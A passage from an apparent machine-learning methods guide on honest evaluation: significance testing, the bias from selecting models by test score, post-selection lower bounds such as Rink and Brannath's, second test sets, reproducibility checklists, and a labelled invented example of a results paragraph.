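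McNemar's test compares two trained networks, so its result might differ with other seeds. To compare the training methods, we can calculate the share of the five new networks that classify each image correctly, then subtract the same share for the five baseline networks. The average of these 10,000 differences is the difference between the methods' average scores, and their standard deviation divided by √10,000 is the sampling error of that average. We still have to report the spread over seeds separately.

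### When the test set guided the selection

Researchers who discover too late that they chose their network by its test score, or who start from a program that does this automatically, should say so next to the score and give the number of models they tried. Even a short search is worth disclosing. Fregonara and colleagues found that tuning on the test set gave a clear advantage with just three configurations on MNIST-1D and the language tasks, and with about fifteen on CIFAR-10.

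A test-tuned score is comparable only with those of models tuned in the same way and about as extensively. This makes comparison difficult for researchers who tune only on validation data but whose strongest published rival is test-tuned. Fregonara and colleagues suggest that such researchers could openly tune on the test set too, since comparing test-tuned models with one another is reasonable. It seems best to report the validation-tuned score as the main result and add a clearly labelled test-tuned score for that one comparison.

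McNemar's probability no longer holds if the test images helped to choose one of the networks. But if all the candidates existed before anyone saw a test score, we can still calculate a lower bound for the winner's population accuracy. The simplest way is Šidák's correction, which is slightly less strict than Bonferroni's. For m models and an overall error level α, it uses the level

1 − (1 − α)^(1/m)

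for each model. Suppose the best of thirty networks scores 95.4% on CIFAR-10. With α = 5%, an ordinary lower bound would be 1.64 standard errors below the score, at 95.1%. Šidák's correction lowers the level to 0.17% and puts the bound 2.93 standard errors below, at 94.8%. This is lower than necessary, because the correction treats the thirty networks as independent, although they make many of the same mistakes.

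### Rink and Brannath's lower bound

Rink and Brannath (2023), in *Post-Selection Confidence Bounds for Prediction Performance*, developed a bound that takes the similarity of the models into account. They recommend keeping several promising models after validation, scoring all of them on the test set and reporting the best. To calculate the bound, a researcher needs only the test labels and every model's predictions:

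1. Draw n examples at random with replacement from the n test examples. Repeat this 10,000 times, and use the same resamples for all the models.
2. Calculate each model's accuracy on every resample.
3. Convert each accuracy to the share of that model's own 10,000 accuracies that are no higher. This puts strong and weak models on the same scale from 0 to 1.
4. In each resample, find the highest of these shares among all the models. Let u be the value that 95% of these maxima do not exceed.
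5. Give more weight to the test examples that the winning model got wrong, which lowers its weighted accuracy. Increase the weight until samples drawn with it would beat the model's actual score with a probability of only 1 − u.
6. Report the weighted accuracy at that point as the lower bound.

Step 4 makes the correction. If all the models gave the same answers, their shares would be equal in every resample, so u would be 0.95 and there would be no correction. With twelve independent models, u would be 0.95^(1/12) ≈ 0.996, as in Šidák's correction. Real models fall between these two cases.

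Step 5 requires no new samples, because the researcher reuses the 10,000 resamples and counts each one more or less heavily according to how likely it would be under the new weights. For plain accuracy, all the examples the model got wrong have one weight and all those it got right have another. The step therefore finds how low the population accuracy could be before the observed score became too surprising. It fails if the winning model made no mistakes. In that case, Rink and Brannath suggest using the Clopper–Pearson bound, which comes directly from coin-flip probabilities.

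They tried the method on recognising malignant breast tissue samples from measurements of cell nuclei. They kept six versions of a simple linear classifier, and the best was right on 96.0% of the 175 test examples. Their lower bound on its accuracy was 92.8%. The Clopper–Pearson bound was 91.0% with Šidák's correction, and 92.6% without correction, for a single model chosen before the test. Allowing for six similar models hardly weakened the bound in this example.

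A 95% lower bound should lie below the model's true accuracy in 95% of studies, and the actual proportion is its coverage. In *Confidence Limits for Prediction Performance*, Rink (2025) measured the coverage of a slightly modified version, which divides each accuracy's deviation by its estimated standard error before step 3. Rink simulated 5,000 datasets for a linear classifier and 5,000 for random forests, and estimated each chosen model's true accuracy on 20,000 further examples.

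| Bound for the best of several models | Coverage, linear classifier | Coverage, random forest |
|---|---|---|
| Rink's version | 95.24% | 95.32% |
| Clopper–Pearson with Šidák | 98.38% | 99.00% |
| Wilson with Šidák | 98.28% | 99.08% |
| Normal approximation with Šidák | 95.74% | 96.42% |

Coverage far above 95% means that a bound is lower than it needs to be. When Rink's bound was valid, it was higher than the corrected Clopper–Pearson and Wilson bounds on every dataset. Keeping several models for the test also led to a slightly better choice. With the linear classifier, the final model was better than the model that did best on validation on 43% of the datasets and worse on 30%.

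These simulations used two-class tasks and no neural networks, and the test sets in Rink and Brannath's original simulations had only 50 to 150 examples. The method should work for CIFAR-10 too, since it uses only predictions. For the thirty networks above, the bound should lie between 94.8% and 95.1%. But the researcher has to include every candidate model, and all of them must exist before the first test score. The bound doesn't account for a thirty-first network designed in response to the first thirty scores, or for ideas taken from earlier papers that used the same test images.

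### A second test set

A score on newer images can help with both problems. Researchers can test a network already trained on the standard training set against CIFAR-10.1, ciFAIR, ImageNetV2 or the 50,000 recovered digits of QMNIST, without retraining it.

Accuracy will usually fall because the new images are harder, so the useful comparison is with other networks. According to the line that Recht and colleagues fitted, a network that scores 95.26% on CIFAR-10 should score about 88.3% on CIFAR-10.1. A much lower score would suggest that the network suits the old test images unusually well. CIFAR-10.1 has only 2,000 images, which gives a standard error of 0.7 points, so this check can detect only a large problem. If researchers also use the second test set for selection, they will need to replace it too.

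### What papers leave out

*Reproducibility in Recommender Systems* surveys 50 papers, 29 of which did not state the type of split. Of the 50, 16 present datasets or tools and three are surveys, so some of these 19 may have had no split to report. Even if none of the 19 had one, at least 10 of the other 31, which compare or re-examine recommenders, did not state the type of split they used. Some papers also identify their dataset only as "MovieLens", which has several versions of different sizes. All 50 appeared in a conference track devoted to reproducibility, so ordinary papers may well report less.

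The problem extends beyond recommenders. *REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023) cites a review of whether 400 papers from leading conferences documented their methods, data and code. None met all the criteria, and papers generally met only 20% to 30% of them.

Checklists are the usual response. McGill University's *The Machine Learning Reproducibility Checklist* (2020) already included the details of the training, validation and test splits. The machine-learning conference NeurIPS rejects submissions without a completed checklist, but authors may answer "no" to a question if they give a good reason. Kapoor and colleagues' *REFORMS* is a list of 32 questions for scientists who use machine learning to support a scientific claim. A typical NeurIPS paper falls outside its scope, though they think parts of it could be useful there. They let authors and referees decide which questions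 apply, and the published version (2024) calls the questions recommendations instead of standards.

| Detail | NeurIPS checklist, 2026 | REFORMS |
|---|---|---|
| Data split | Yes | Yes |
| Dataset version | Yes | Yes |
| How the authors chose hyperparameters | Yes | Yes, with the ranges searched |
| Number of models tried | Indirectly | Partly, as a description of all trained models |
| Choice and tuning of baselines | No direct question | A justification of the baselines |
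| Duplicates across the split | No | Yes |
| Error bars | Yes, with the source of variation | Yes, with the method of calculation |

For the indirect question in the NeurIPS checklist, authors should disclose whether the whole project used more computing than the reported experiments, for example because of preliminary or failed runs. A large difference suggests many unreported trials, but it doesn't show which images the researchers used to judge them. An honest account of how they chose the hyperparameters would reveal tuning on the test set, but the checklist has no direct question about whether test scores influenced the choice of model. Under REFORMS, authors do have to justify that their modelling steps, including tuning and model selection, used no information from the test set.

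Checklists may lead more authors to share their code and data. According to Kapoor and colleagues, about half of the papers submitted to NeurIPS in 2018 came with the code and data needed to reproduce the results. In 2019, after the conference introduced a checklist, more than 75% did. Other pressures on authors may have contributed to the rise.

### A worked results paragraph

The following paragraph describes an invented experiment that uses the numbers above:

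> We used the standard CIFAR-10 split without removing any images. We drew 5,000 training images at random, 500 per class, for validation, and our code includes the list. We tried 30 random configurations of our network and 30 of the baseline, drawn from the same ranges, and chose the best of each by validation accuracy (95.1% and 94.8%). As planned, we then retrained both on all 50,000 training images with five new seeds and scored the ten networks once on the test set. Our network averaged 95.26% and the baseline 94.92%, with standard deviations over seeds of 0.13 and 0.11 points. The sampling error of each score was about 0.2 points. The difference of 0.34 points has a standard error of 0.10 points over test images. With the first seed, exactly one of the two networks was right on 263 images, and ours was right on 153 of these (McNemar's test, p = 0.008). On ciFAIR-10, the averages were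 94.81% and 94.46%. Both designs build on networks that earlier researchers developed with the same test images. We used no pretrained networks.

| Detail in the paragraph | What a reader can conclude |
|---|---|
| Standard split, no images removed | The scores are comparable with published ones, including any benefit from duplicates. |
| List of validation images | Another group can repeat the selection exactly. |
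| Thirty configurations each, same ranges | Neither method had more chances, and the search inflated the validation scores, not the test scores. |
| Validation accuracy of 95.1% | The test score is only 0.16 points higher, which chance or the extra training images could explain. |
| Retraining "as planned" | The authors did not choose between two versions by test score. |
| Five new seeds, all in the average | The result is not one lucky run. |
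| Spread over seeds and sampling error | More seeds would hardly make the 95.26% more precise. |
| Difference with its own standard error | The lead is 3.4 standard errors, although the separate sampling errors look too large to support it. |
| McNemar's test on the first seed | The first pair of networks also differs by more than chance would explain. |
| ciFAIR-10 scores | The lead is still 0.35 points, so duplicates do not explain it. |
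| Earlier use of the test images | Both scores may contain some inflation that this experiment cannot measure. |
| No pretrained networks | The networks could not have seen test images in a pretraining collection. |

If the researchers had chosen the configurations by test accuracy, they would have to say so instead of writing "by validation accuracy". They would also have to stop citing the p-value and the standard error of the difference as evidence for the lead, and add that the baseline had the same advantage. If they had saved the test predictions of all thirty networks, they could replace the usual interval around the score with Rink and Brannath's lower bound for the best of the thirty.
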